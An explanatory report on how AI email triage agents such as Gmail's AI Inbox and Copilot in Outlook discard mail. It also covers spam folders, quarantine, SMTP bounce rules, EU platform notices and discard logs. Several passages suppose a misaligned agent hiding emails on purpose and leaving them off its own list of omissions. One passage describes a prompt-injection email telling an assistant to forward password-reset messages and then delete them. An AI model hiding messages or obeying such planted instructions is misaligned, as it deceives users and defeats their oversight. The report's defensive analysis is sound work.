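# Seeing and controlling what AI filters discard from email, news and search

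## What do AI triage agents discard, and why is it hard to notice?

An AI triage agent decides which incoming messages, news stories or search results to show a person. Older tools did part of this job by sorting messages by type. A spam filter catches junk, and webmail tabs separate advertising and social-network notices from ordinary mail. A triage agent uses a large language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes everyday text, to judge what matters to an individual reader, and it often shows a summary instead of the messages.

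Such agents reached ordinary inboxes in 2026. In January Google, which says Gmail has 3 billion users, announced AI Inbox, a feature that "filters out the clutter", according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*. Some people go further and give a language model their whole account, according to *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software website. The model reads every message, decides which to ignore, drafts some replies for approval and sends others by itself.

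A discard is any decision that keeps an item from the user's attention, whether the agent deletes the item, moves it, ranks it low or leaves it out of a summary. Most discards are presumably right, which is why people want the agent. A discard is false if the user would have wanted to see the item. Users can't easily tell false discards from good ones because they don't notice the item in either case.

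Proposals for making discards visible include inspectable folders modelled on the spam folder, logs, random checks, outside audits and legal duties such as those in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets transparency and user-choice rules for online services. How well any of these could work depends on where in the process a message is discarded.

### One email's route

Suppose a clinic's booking system writes on Monday morning that Thursday's appointment has moved to Wednesday.

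The spam filter checks the email first, using signals such as the sender's reputation and how closely the message resembles known junk. Thousands of nearly identical notices from one system look somewhat like junk. If the email passes, Gmail files it under a tab such as Primary, Social or Promotions. Both steps are older than language models, and a triage agent that runs after them may never receive what they removed.

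Next, the agent selects the messages that might matter and ranks them, because the screen has room for only some. (A real product may do both in one pass.) Last, it writes a summary. Even if the clinic's email gets this far, the summary can leave out what the patient needs to know. "You have a clinic appointment this week" is true, but a patient who reads nothing else will still turn up on Thursday.

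| What the agent does | Where the email is afterwards | How the reader could still find it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | In the trash for a while, then nowhere | By checking the trash in time |
| Moves it | In spam, an archive, a folder or another tab | By opening that place |
| Ranks it low | In the inbox, below the point where the reader stops | By scrolling on |
| Leaves it, or its main point, out of the summary | In the inbox, perhaps one click behind the summary | By opening it in spite of the summary |

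Only deletion can destroy the message. The other three leave it intact, but that may not help much, since people use a triage agent so that they don't have to scroll to the bottom or open everything. Omission from a summary is probably the hardest to spot, because the email stays visible but readers who have seen the summary have less reason to open it.

Search works the same way. Gmail can answer a typed question with an AI Overview, a short generated answer above the results. According to Google's *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, Gmail first finds the most relevant emails and then generates the answer from those. The second step cannot restore an email that the first step missed. One of Google's sample questions is "Did the customer reply about the commercial sale?" If the first step missed the customer's reply because it used unexpected words, the answer could be a confident no. The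 overview is unavailable when the user types a search operator such as "from:", so anyone who wants to check the answer against a plain list of that customer's emails has to run a second search.

### Gmail's AI Inbox and Copilot in Outlook

AI Inbox is a useful example because Google has documented much of what it skips. The feature sits in Gmail's menu beside the ordinary inbox, which stays available. One list suggests to-dos, such as a bill with its due date, and another, "topics to catch up on", gives short summaries of updates from several threads. According to Information Age's *Get ready for Gmail's AI Inbox*, beta footage showed only these digests and no individual emails. Google wrote at the launch that the system works out which senders matter from signals such as whom the user emails often, who is in the contact list and what relationships it can infer from the content of messages.

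Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox* lists what AI Inbox excluded as of mid-2026. AI Inbox draws only on the Primary tab. It filters out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. It does not support attachments, encrypted emails or delegated inboxes, which one person runs on behalf of another.

Several of these rules make sense. A user who muted a thread, for example, has already made a decision about it. The Primary-tab rule is different because Gmail may have sorted the message without the user's input. If the tab sorter misclassifies the clinic's notice as a promotion, AI Inbox will carry over that error and not surface the notice. The attachment rule could matter as much, since a lot of important mail arrives as a PDF with a one-line note, and an agent that reads only the note has little information to judge it by.

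AI triage can catch useful emails that users would otherwise miss. Android Authority's hands-on review *I thought I'd hate Gmail's new AI Inbox, but it's surprisingly great* (June 2026) credits the feature with catching a parking warning that an apartment complex had sent under the subject line "A new post has been added to the wall", which most people would skip. But the reviewer found the lists bare at times and thought the feature probably filters out too much. When the reviewer and their partner received the same emails, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted them for only one of the two, which neither could have noticed without seeing the other's mailbox.

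Items in AI Inbox link back to related emails. Blake Barnes, Google's vice-president of product for Gmail, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types*, that exact citations in AI Overviews let users verify the source for themselves. Citations help users check what a summary contains, but they don't help with an email that the summary never used, and Google's help page doesn't describe any list of omitted items.

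Google began opening AI Inbox to AI Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States in May 2026. In October it began reaching Workspace accounts, which employers pay for, though still only in the US and in English (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). According to Google's release note for that expansion, as copied in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), administrators have no control over the feature. The note doesn't mention a way to see omitted mail. Summaries are spreading faster than AI Inbox. In September, according to Releasebot, AI Overviews in Gmail search expanded from the US to English-language users on paid plans worldwide, except for personal accounts in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. In November Google began extending its summaries of long threads to many more workplace and school accounts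 (Sood, 2026, *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*).

AI triage agents may become more autonomous. Barnes described to Lichtenberg a progression from suggestions, to actions that await approval, to an autopilot for chosen kinds of email. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found code in the Gmail app for a "Start with Gemini" button that would have Gemini work on a listed task and hold the result for the user to review. Google may never release the button, but if it does, users will review only the results of tasks that AI Inbox listed.

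Microsoft's Copilot in Outlook changes the mailbox itself when the user gives it an instruction. Microsoft says typed commands can archive, delete, move or mark emails as junk, among other things. A confirmation card appears only when a command affects more than five emails. One of Microsoft's examples is "Archive all unread emails from Sarah today". If there were four, Copilot would archive them all without asking for confirmation, even if one was important. Copilot can also create inbox rules, which continue to sort new mail as it arrives, so a loosely worded command given in March could still cause emails to be discarded in June.

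### One-sided feedback

Take an example mailbox with round numbers. It receives 120 messages a day, of which the agent shows 20 and discards 100. Over 30 days that makes 600 shown and 3,000 discarded. Suppose the user would have wanted 0.3% of the discards. That is nine messages, or about two a week. (These figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any product.)

The feedback controls that Google describes for AI Inbox work only on items the user can see. Buttons for positive and negative feedback sit next to each to-do or topic. The controls that Google announced in May let the user mark a task as done, dismiss an unhelpful suggestion or mark a topic's emails as read. Google describes no button for reporting an email that AI Inbox should have shown but left out, and such a button would be hard to use because the user would first have to know about the email.

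Suppose the operator, the company that builds or runs the agent, trains it on those reactions. Google's help page does not explain what the company does with ratings, so this is an argument about how such a system would behave, not a finding about Gmail. If the agent overrates a shop's newsletter, it shows the newsletter, collects a few bad ratings and lowers its estimate. If it underrates the clinic, it shows nothing and collects no ratings, so the low estimate persists. Machine-learning researchers call this one-sided feedback. Lenders have the same problem, because a bank that turns an applicant down never finds out whether he would have repaid.

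Meanwhile the agent appears to improve. As the newsletters disappear, more of the 20 daily items are useful, and the nine lost messages aren't shown anywhere. A satisfied user therefore has every reason to trust the agent more and open the ordinary inbox less.

Users do sometimes discover what the agent missed. The clinic may phone, or the user may come across its email in the ordinary inbox and answer it. Google counts frequent correspondence as a sign of importance, so a few such answers might raise the priority of the clinic's later messages. But this favours senders who have another way to reach the user and a reason to persist over a stranger who writes once, with a job offer or a complaint. One control in AI Inbox also makes a chance discovery in the ordinary inbox less likely. According to Google, when the user marks topics as read, the emails behind them are marked as read in the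 ordinary inbox too, so they no longer stand out there.

### Error, bias and intent

When Lichtenberg asked about viral stories of AI agents that had accidentally deleted an entire inbox, Barnes called them a cautionary tale. An empty inbox is easier to notice than nine missing messages in a month, which could have three quite different causes.

The losses could be random errors, scattered across senders and topics. The model might misjudge one oddly phrased email and get the next one right. Random error may be why the couple with matching emails had different AI Inboxes, but differences in their contacts or habits would explain it equally well, and nothing in the review shows which explanation is right.

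The lost messages could come from systematic filtering, which means discards that fall more heavily on some senders, topics or views than on comparable ones, whatever the cause. This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that favours frequent correspondents will tend to put first-time writers at a disadvantage, and one that cannot read encrypted mail may lose more messages from lawyers than from shops. Overall numbers can hide the pattern. Losing one message from each of nine unrelated senders is a nuisance, but losing all nine from a tenants' association that wrote nine times that month cuts off that sender altogether. The elusion rate, the share of discarded items that turn out to be wanted, is 0.3% in both cases.

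The filtering could also be deliberate, to serve an aim of the operator, an outside manipulator or the AI system itself. An operator could downrank a competitor's offers or embarrassing news about itself. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could hide messages that interfere with those aims.

An outsider can try to make a triage agent discard mail by sending it instructions, because the agent has to read whatever strangers send. *Agentic Email* reproduces an example from Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, in which a message asks "Simon's assistant" to forward his password-reset emails to another address and then delete them from his inbox. The deletion would hide the theft from him. Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", an agent that combines untrusted content, sensitive information and the ability to communicate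 externally. The essay, from February 2026, mentions that William Peltomäki easily built an exploit, but its author had not heard of any major security failure from agentic email.

The essay also describes a person who, as a precaution, gives the agent read-only access and no internet connection, and has it write its drafts and proposed actions to a plain text file. This would stop the agent from deleting or moving anything, but it would still decide what to leave out of the file, which is harder to notice. A manipulator can also keep a message from being seen without getting the agent to delete it. If the agent shows 20 items a day, a planted message that gets selected pushes another one out.

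### Five tests for a safeguard

Detecting a random slip and detecting a planned omission are different jobs, and a tool can be good at one and useless at the other. Five questions help to compare the tools:

1. Does it show the dropped items? A citation under a summary does not. A spam folder does, for whatever the spam filter put there.
2. Does something other than the filter make the record? An agent that overlooks an email can overlook it again when it lists what it left out, and an agent that hides an email on purpose has a reason to keep it off the list.
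3. Can it catch rare, targeted discards? The nine wanted messages are one in 333 of the month's discards. A single suppressed letter from a lawyer would be one in 3,000.
4. Can it separate intent from accident? The clinic's email is equally absent whether the tab sorter misfiled it or someone arranged for it to vanish, and the remedies are very different.
5. Will people use it? The user took on an agent in order to read less mail, and a safeguard that works by handing the mail back has that against it from the start.

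## What do spam folders and quarantine digests show about inspectable filtering?

Most people with an email account can already inspect some of what their provider filters out by opening the spam folder. But a mail server can also refuse a message, an administrator's quarantine can hold it, or it can land in a secondary tab. Recipients can see less of a message the earlier it is filtered out.

### Refusal at the mail server

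Gmail blocks some messages before they reach any mailbox folder, so the recipient has nothing to inspect. Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* lists two possible reasons: the wording looks like spam, or the sender has a history of sending spam.

Google now requires anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, which means proving that each message comes from the domain it claims. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, the company began enforcing its sender rules more strictly in November 2025, including by temporarily or permanently rejecting messages that break them.

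Puneeth (2025), in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, announced similar requirements for Outlook.com, Microsoft's consumer mail service. Microsoft then decided to reject mail that failed them, partly to "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder", as quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Rejection ends that confusion, but it also keeps the message out of the junk folder, the only place the recipient might have found it. The sender still gets a bounce message with an error code, according to Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*.

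Recipients can't prevent these refusals by putting the sender on their own safe list. A reply on Microsoft's blog explained that honouring those lists would follow users' preferences but might slow improvements in email security across the industry. Microsoft's documents aren't fully consistent about the rule. Under its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* as they stood in August 2026, such mail would still go to the junk folder first and be rejected only if the problem continued.

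Suppose the clinic's booking company sends thousands of notices a day and misconfigures its email authentication. Under the stricter rule, a patient who had marked the clinic as safe still wouldn't find the notice, even in the junk folder.

### Quarantine held by an administrator

Workplaces and schools can add a quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox where messages wait for review. In Google's version, an administrator decides what to hold, such as mail with certain attachments, words or senders. Recipients are "never notified when a message is quarantined," according to Google's *Set up email quarantine*.

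The administrator can let chosen staff review quarantined messages, and Google's *Manage quarantined messages* explains that their privileges determine which ones they can see. A reviewer can release a message or block it, and one blocking option deletes it without telling the sender. If nobody acts, Google deletes the message after 30 days, and only an organisation with a separate archive can still retrieve it. An employee could therefore be waiting for an email that a colleague has already deleted, with nothing in their mailbox to show that it arrived.

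Microsoft gives recipients more access. According to its user guide, they can by default view, release or delete messages quarantined as bulk mail, spam, impersonation or ordinary phishing (fake messages meant to steal passwords or money). Only administrators can see high-confidence phishing, malware and anything caught by mail flow rules, which the organisation writes itself.

There is a good reason to keep malware away from people who might open it. Mail flow rules are more troubling, because an organisation can use them for any purpose. An employer could use one to quarantine a union's emails to its staff, and by default the staff wouldn't see them in quarantine either. Microsoft keeps an audit record of what users and administrators do with quarantined messages, but presents it as a tool for administrators.

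Under the default anti-spam policy, messages quarantined as spam or phishing stay in quarantine for 15 days, and administrators can choose any period from 1 to 30 days, according to Microsoft's overview of quarantine. Malware and mail caught by mail flow rules stay for 30 days. Nobody can recover a message from quarantine after its retention period ends.

### How a quarantine digest works

People rarely have a reason to visit a quarantine, so Microsoft can email them a digest of the messages held there. The digest lists each message's sender address, subject line and time of quarantine. Administrators can send it every four hours, daily or weekly. If an organisation sent the digest weekly but kept quarantined messages for only one day, most of the messages listed would already have been deleted.

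The digest also has links for acting on each message. "Review message" opens its details, including the reason for the quarantine and the expiry date. Depending on the organisation's policy, the recipient may also get "Release", which delivers the message, or "Request release", which asks an administrator to decide. Administrators can let recipients request the release of malware or high-confidence phishing, but no policy can let recipients release it themselves.

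An administrator can also leave the digest off. According to Microsoft's page on quarantine notifications, they are off in two of its default policies, including DefaultFullAccessPolicy. Under that policy, a user may be allowed to release a message but not be notified that it exists.

By default, the quarantine page and the digest leave out messages quarantined because the user or an administrator blocked the sender. The user can change a setting to show them on the quarantine page. Searching that page by subject requires the entire subject line, which is hard to provide for an email the user has never seen.

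Gmail users had no quarantine digest as of 2024, according to *Managing Trash and Spam*, a college help page that tells them to check the spam folder instead.

A digest has one clear advantage over a folder because it comes to the reader. But it arrives as an email, so a triage agent that ranks automated notices low could bury it. Anyone who adds an agent to a workplace account would need to exempt the digest from triage.

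### Junk folders and tabs

The junk folder is the most inspectable part of the system because it holds whole messages, which the recipient can open and move back. Gmail deletes spam after 30 days, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*. Outlook.com deletes junk between 10 and 30 days after it arrives, according to Microsoft's *Mail goes to the Junk folder by mistake*. The period can differ between organisations, and Ontario Tech University's *Managing junk email in Microsoft Outlook* gives 60 days.

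The folder also lets users give feedback on what the filter discarded, which AI Inbox does not. A user who finds the clinic's notice there can press "Not spam" to correct the filter, but this only works if the user looks in the folder.

Google (2012) also added a brief explanation to the top of every message in Gmail's spam folder, while remarking that users "should never have to look" there. Current reasons include a lookalike address, an unconfirmed sender, an administrator's policy and an earlier attempt to unsubscribe. Some include a next step, such as contacting the administrator. The reasons may not always be right. A reader commenting on Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025) complained that Gmail was sending newsletters to spam because the reader had supposedly reported them, which the reader denied. One comment is weak evidence, and the reader may have reported them and forgotten, but there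 was no obvious way for the reader to check.

Tabs are the mildest form of filtering. A message under Gmail's Promotions tab or in the "Other" half of Outlook's inbox is still ordinary mail, and the deletion deadline for junk doesn't apply to it. Recipients can inspect all of this mail for as long as the mailbox keeps it, but the risk is that they may never open the tab.

### How often filters err, and how often people check

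A spam filter's false-positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly treats as junk. The elusion rate is the share of messages in the spam folder that the recipient wanted. Suppose a filter junks one legitimate message in 1,000, and the recipient wanted that message. A person who receives 1,000 legitimate messages and 200 pieces of spam will find about one wanted message among 200 in the folder. With 2,000 pieces of spam, it will be about one among 2,000. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases, but the second person has ten times as much to search.

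Google's and Microsoft's help pages on junk and quarantine give neither rate, so they provide no recent measurements to replace these assumed numbers. The delivery rates that marketers publish can't replace them either. The DMA, a British marketing trade body, cites a rate of 98.1% but points out that it counts every message the server accepted, including those that then went to junk. Even counting the marketing emails in junk folders would not measure false discards, since many recipients don't want those emails.

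There are figures on how often people look, though they come from surveys by organisations with a stake in email marketing.

| Survey | Looks often | Looks rarely | Never looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, undated, cites a 2023 report | 77% at least weekly, including 48% at least daily | 18% less than weekly | 5% |
| ZeroBounce, 1,091 people, in circulation by January 2025 | 23% monthly | 25% a few times a year | 14% |

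The second row comes from *Into The Inbox*, a report by ZeroBounce, which sells email verification. Only the monthly figure comes from MediaPost's coverage instead. The report is labeled 2026, but ZeroBounce had published the same figures a year earlier. Overall, 76% of respondents check their spam folder and 14% never do; the remaining 10% are unexplained.

The two surveys disagree too much for either to deserve much weight, and both rely on self-reports. People can also open a folder without reading everything in it, so someone who glances at the top ten subject lines every day would count as a daily checker but could still miss the clinic's message.

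Deletion deadlines make infrequent checking much less useful. Gmail deletes spam after 30 days, so a user who checks four times a year, at even intervals, can see at most 120 days' worth and will miss about two-thirds of the year's spam. Tabs have no such deadline, but people may neglect them more. In ZeroBounce's survey, 25% of respondents said they never check Promotions, compared with 14% for spam.

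We can learn little from these surveys about workplace digests, which reach people without any effort from them. Microsoft's audit records could show how many quarantined messages employees release, but its documentation gives no totals. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the filter makes few mistakes or that few employees read the digest.

### From public blocklists to private classifiers

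People once had more say over the filtering criteria. Early email had no way to verify senders, and in the 1990s administrators fought junk with improvised keyword rules. Volunteers then built blocklists, databases of internet addresses known to send spam, which any mail-server operator could use. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) trace how a few large providers came to do the filtering instead.

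Some blocklists crudely covered whole ranges of addresses, which cut off regions or providers along with the abusers. Critics called this "digital redlining". Pew Research Center (2003) found that internet users worried that other people's filters were screening out their important emails. But the criteria for listing were fairly open, blocked senders could ask for removal, and people argued about the rules in public forums and in court.

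From the mid-2000s, spammers sent their mail through large networks of hijacked home computers. Providers responded with classifiers, machine-learning systems that sort mail using patterns in data from many customers. Classifiers handled huge volumes of changing spam better than blocklists did, but they depended on data that only large providers had. They also did not show senders why their mail was filtered. Coordination moved to M3AAWG, an industry group that restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. According to Gamba and colleagues, inboxes became much cleaner, but the organised capacity to challenge the filtering criteria collapsed.

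They say their cases don't settle whether cleaner inboxes required this loss. Better classifiers winning an arms race would explain much of the same history, though in their view not all of it. They point to ad blocking, where volunteers maintain public filter lists that anyone can copy and change. One Firefox blocker that uses such lists stops far more advertising than the filter built into Chrome. The comparison shows that open criteria can work well, but it is a weak guide to email, because anyone who loads a web page can see its ads, whereas volunteers can't see private messages. "Collapsed" may also be too strong, since the same history includes later blocklists with formal procedures.

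The obstacle is greater for triage agents. A blocklist entry was a public claim about an address, so everyone could dispute the same claim. An agent judges whether an email matters to one person, based on that person's private mail, so two recipients who disagree with their agents may have no common rule to dispute.

### From a junk folder to a summary

The junk folder would make some systematic filtering easy to detect. If nine emails from the tenants' association had gone there, the recipient could search for the sender and find all nine. Outsiders can count such messages too, which is why spam folders mattered in the dispute over Gmail's treatment of political email. Neither the recipient nor an outsider could tell from the folder alone whether the filtering was intentional.

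When an AI agent leaves emails out of a summary, the recipient has no equivalent of a spam folder to check. Even if the originals are still in the inbox, no label shows which ones the agent used and which it left out.

An email program could build the missing folder by listing every message that arrived and removing those the summary links to. In the example mailbox, that would leave 100 messages a day. Ordinary software could do this without asking the agent what it had omitted, so an agent that overlooked or hid an email couldn't keep it off the list. The software would have to record messages on arrival, before the agent could delete any. The folder would still miss partial omissions, such as a summary that links to the clinic's email but leaves out the new day.

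A folder of the triage agent's discards would be harder to check than a junk folder. Most spam is recognisable from the sender and subject line, so a wanted message may stand out. The agent's discards are mostly legitimate mail, so the reader has to judge each one. At 100 discards a day, a complete digest would list most of the messages that used to reach the inbox.

Finding discarded items by subtraction also requires a complete list of what came in. A mailbox has such a list for the messages its server accepted. An agent that selects news or search results chooses from a much larger pool, and no such list exists unless the agent or the search service records the candidates it considered.

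## Should the sender be told that a message was filtered out?

The recipient of a discarded email doesn't know it exists, but the sender does, and often knows why it matters. A clinic that learned its notice had gone unseen could phone the patient. Email has long had rules about reporting failures to senders, but they mostly stop applying once a triage agent starts work.

### What the email standard requires

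Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). Under the version in *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), a receiving server that answers "250 OK" at the end of a message accepts responsibility for delivering it or passing it on. The server must not then lose the message for "frivolous reasons", such as a crash or a predictable shortage of resources. If delivery later fails, the server must send the sender a failure report.

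The same principle covers unwanted mail, so a server should deliver whatever it can, regardless of content, and return the rest. Klensin concedes that this may be impractical now that junk vastly outnumbers wanted mail, so servers may in practice drop messages without telling anyone. But he calls silent dropping "extremely dangerous" and reserves it for messages that are almost certainly seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. *SMTP* (2025), a draft successor from the Internet Engineering Task Force, keeps the warning but also allows silent dropping of messages that "pose a significant risk".

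Few of the messages a triage agent discards would meet that test. An appointment notice, for example, is neither fraudulent nor risky. The agent doesn't break the rule, though, because it usually acts after the server has met its obligation by putting the message in the mailbox. An email that an agent archives unread counts as delivered, just as one in the junk folder does.

### Refuse, bounce or drop

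When one server has a message for another, it connects, gives a return address for failure reports, names the recipient and transmits the content. A receiving server that doesn't want the message has three choices:

1. **Refuse it during the connection.** The server answers with an error code, normally 550 for a policy reason, instead of "250 OK". It never accepted the message, so the sending server still has it and can tell its own user. Microsoft chose this method for bulk mail that fails authentication.
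2. **Accept it and send a bounce later.** The server answers "250 OK", closes the connection and examines the message afterwards. If it then rejects the message, it emails a failure report to the return address. The report itself has an empty return address, which stops two servers from bouncing each other's bounces forever.
3. **Accept it and drop it.** The server answers "250 OK" and deletes the message. The sender sees exactly what a successful delivery would have produced.

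Late bounces can harm people who had nothing to do with the message, because even casual users can forge a return address. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages with a stranger's return address, and the receiving servers accept them all but later bounce 5%. The stranger gets 50,000 failure reports about mail they never sent. Engineers call this backscatter. Klensin therefore advises sites not to bounce hostile mail unless they are confident that the bounce will reach someone who can use it.

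Sender authentication has made late notices safer than they were in 2008, since a server could limit them to mail whose domain has been verified. Verifying the domain still doesn't show who there wrote the message.

A refusal mostly avoids backscatter because it goes to the machine delivering the message. But a triage agent would struggle to use one. An agent that picks the day's 20 most important messages can't rank Monday morning's email until it has seen the rest of Monday's. The server also gives one answer for the whole message, even if several of its users are recipients, so it can't read the content and then refuse it for only one of them. Speed is a lesser obstacle, since the standard tells sending servers to wait ten minutes for the final answer and a language model can read an email in seconds.

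Any answer also helps a spammer. Klensin notes that accepting a message can attract more junk by confirming that the address works, and a refusal shows the spammer that the wording needs to change. Spammers can already test a provider's general filter by opening an account there and mailing themselves, but they can't do that with an agent that has learned one person's priorities. If such an agent sent notices to senders, an attacker would learn the result of every attempt, including attempts to plant instructions in the email, even though the user isn't told what the agent discards.

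### The statement of reasons in European platform law

People who post on online platforms in the EU have a stronger right to be told about filtering than people who send email. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to send a user a statement of reasons when they restrict that user's content because they consider it illegal or against their terms. This duty covers reduced visibility as well as removal. A Dutch court has already ruled on hidden demotion, often called shadowbanning.

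Like the email standard, the law makes an exception for spam. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a service doesn't have to provide a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or if it has no electronic contact details for the user. Media companies get more protection than ordinary users. Since August 2025, very large platforms must give them reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platform's terms, according to an answer published by the European Parliament.

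Article 17 is only a partial model for triage agents. A platform doesn't have to send a statement when it ranks a post low because few people would enjoy it, and most of what an agent discards is filtered out for a similar reason. A notice from someone's triage agent would also appear to reveal what that person thinks of the sender, whereas a statement from Instagram reveals a company's judgement about a post.

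### What the public database shows about mandatory notices

Online platforms must also submit each statement to a public database, without the content itself. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026. This is by far the largest test of making companies explain their filtering, and the results are poor.

Many of the explanations are vague. The law requires reasons "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark for this, as Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*. They report an earlier estimate that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms rather than a law. They partly blame the form, which makes platforms choose one of 17 categories. A banned product fits under both "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products" and a catch-all for other breaches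 of the terms, and no rule determines which to use.

Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. None named a route of appeal, but the database has no field for one. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, 23 of the statements come from a single day, and a language model coded them before the author checked the results. Users may also have received fuller statements than the public entries. Still, the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) argued similarly in a complaint about Facebook that generic reasons don't let users decide whether to change their behaviour or challenge the restriction.

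The counts are unreliable too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million database entries from eight platforms with the companies' own reports for the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions six of the platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's own report |
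|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

The two columns should roughly match, but they differ, and Trujillo and colleagues can't tell why or which is closer to the truth. An action missing from both would not show up in the comparison. Some entries also arrived late. The median delay was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok, but close to zero for LinkedIn. An earlier study by Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, found entries from four platforms that gave a moderation date earlier than the content's publication date.

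These faults limit what researchers can learn from the database about systematic filtering. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion entries from the months around the 2024 European Parliament elections and found no meaningful change in moderation. They couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database's structure had hidden a change.

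The company that runs a triage agent could satisfy a duty to notify senders with a label like "low priority", which is as uninformative as "violates our terms". Even that notice would have some value to a sender, because knowing that nobody has seen the message is enough reason to phone.

### A doctor's letter

Suppose a doctor's practice emails a patient a PDF letter saying that a blood test needs repeating within two weeks. The email's only text is "Please see attached." The agent doesn't read attachments, so it classifies the email as routine paperwork and archives it.

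If the agent sends no notice, the practice sees a normal delivery and has no reason to follow up. The patient may not find out until the two weeks have passed.

Now suppose the practice gets a notice that the email arrived but an automated assistant archived it, so the patient may not have seen it. A receptionist phones on Wednesday. The patient books the test and tells the agent to show the practice's emails in future, which corrects a mistake the agent would otherwise never have heard about. Many mailing systems stop writing to an address after repeated delivery failures, so a notice that looked like an ordinary bounce could get the patient removed from the practice's list. The notice also has to reach a person, but automated systems often send from an address that nobody reads.

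A sender can also spot patterns that no single recipient could. If the practice wrote to 400 patients and received 120 such notices, it would know that the problem affected more than one mailbox, but not whether the cause was attachments or deliberate suppression. An agent that hid letters on purpose wouldn't send notices about them, so ordinary mail software would have to do it, based on what happened to each message.

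But suppose the same patient also gets an email from a former partner who won't leave them alone, and the agent archives it. The former partner would learn from the same notice that the address works and that another wording might get through. In a milder case, an aunt who sends holiday photos would learn that her nephew's software had put them aside before he had made any decision about them.

People can throw away a paper letter without telling the writer, and many email programs let them decline to send a read receipt. Automatic notices that a message was filtered out would take away that choice. They would also look like a rejection, whereas a sender can explain silence in many ways.

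The agent could try to notify the doctor and not the former partner, but it would have to judge which senders matter, and it has just misjudged the doctor. The decision about who gets a notice therefore has to be separate from the judgement that led the agent to discard the message.

Volume is also a problem. Notifying the sender of every message discarded from the example mailbox would generate 3,000 automated emails a month, and many recipients' agents would probably archive them.

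### Narrower kinds of notice

Senders can already request delivery notifications through an optional extension to SMTP, but these requests "have not been widely implemented and deployed" (Klensin and Murchison, 2026, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*). Even a narrow notification scheme for triage agents would need many mail providers to adopt it.

One option is to notify only known contacts. This would exclude most spammers and cut the number of notices sharply. But an agent that favours familiar senders probably makes fewer mistakes with them, so the notices would go where they are least needed, and a stranger with a job offer would get none. A list that the user draws up for this purpose would work better, because it could include the doctor, the school and the landlord but leave out relatives. The doctor's practice would have learned that its letter was filtered out,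 provided it wrote from the address on the list. A sender whom the user didn't think to include would still not be told.

Bulk senders could get totals instead of individual notices. A mail provider might tell the clinic's booking company that agents had shown 60% of last week's notices and archived the rest. If the figure had been 95% the week before, the company would know that something had changed, but not which patients were affected. The provider would need safeguards, because a sender could write to one target and 99 accounts of their own, then subtract the known results to find out what happened to the target's copy. A minimum number of recipients wouldn't prevent this by itself, and it would exclude small senders such as the tenants' association. The company that runs the agent may also produce the totals, and the DSA database shows how much two reports of the same filtering can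 differ.

Letting senders appeal to the recipient reveals the least. The user could state in an email signature or on a website that an AI agent sorts their mail, and give a phone number or web form as another way to reach them. Senders would learn nothing about what happened to a particular message, so the former partner would get no confirmation and a spammer could not tell whether a test message got through. The appeal has to bypass the agent, which could otherwise discard it too, and ordinary software could limit each sender to one appeal a month. Spammers could get around that limit by inventing new addresses, unless the form required something hard to fake.

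This route depends on the sender suspecting a problem. A practice that expects a reply within two days will probably use it, but one that sends results and assumes patients read them will not.

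## What should a log of discarded items record, and who should keep it?

A discard log would list every message that the agent kept from its recipients, with the time, the action and the reason. Recipients could then find out what happened to a message without waiting for the sender to suspect a problem. The log's reliability would depend on which software writes each field.

### An entry for the clinic's email

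Suppose the agent archived the clinic's notice about the changed appointment. The log entry could look like this.

| Field | Sample entry | Who writes it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | 7f3a91@booking.clinic.example | Mail server | Compare it with the email's header |
| Arrival time | Monday 5 October 2026, 08:14:07 | Mail server | Compare it with the email's header |
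| Action | Archived, left out of the daily summary | Email program | Look in the archive and the summary |
| Version | Triage model 4.2, user's rules version 11 | Email program | Compare it with the operator's release records |
| Stated reason | "Routine reminder, no change to appointment" | Triage agent | Read the email (a partial check) |
| Confidence | 0.91 | Triage agent | Check many discards with similar scores |
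| Recovery link | Open in archive | Email program | Click on it |

The identifier lets software match the entry to the server's record. The version helps an investigator see whether discards changed after an update. If the agent had deleted the email, the link would also need an expiry date, because the trash empties automatically.

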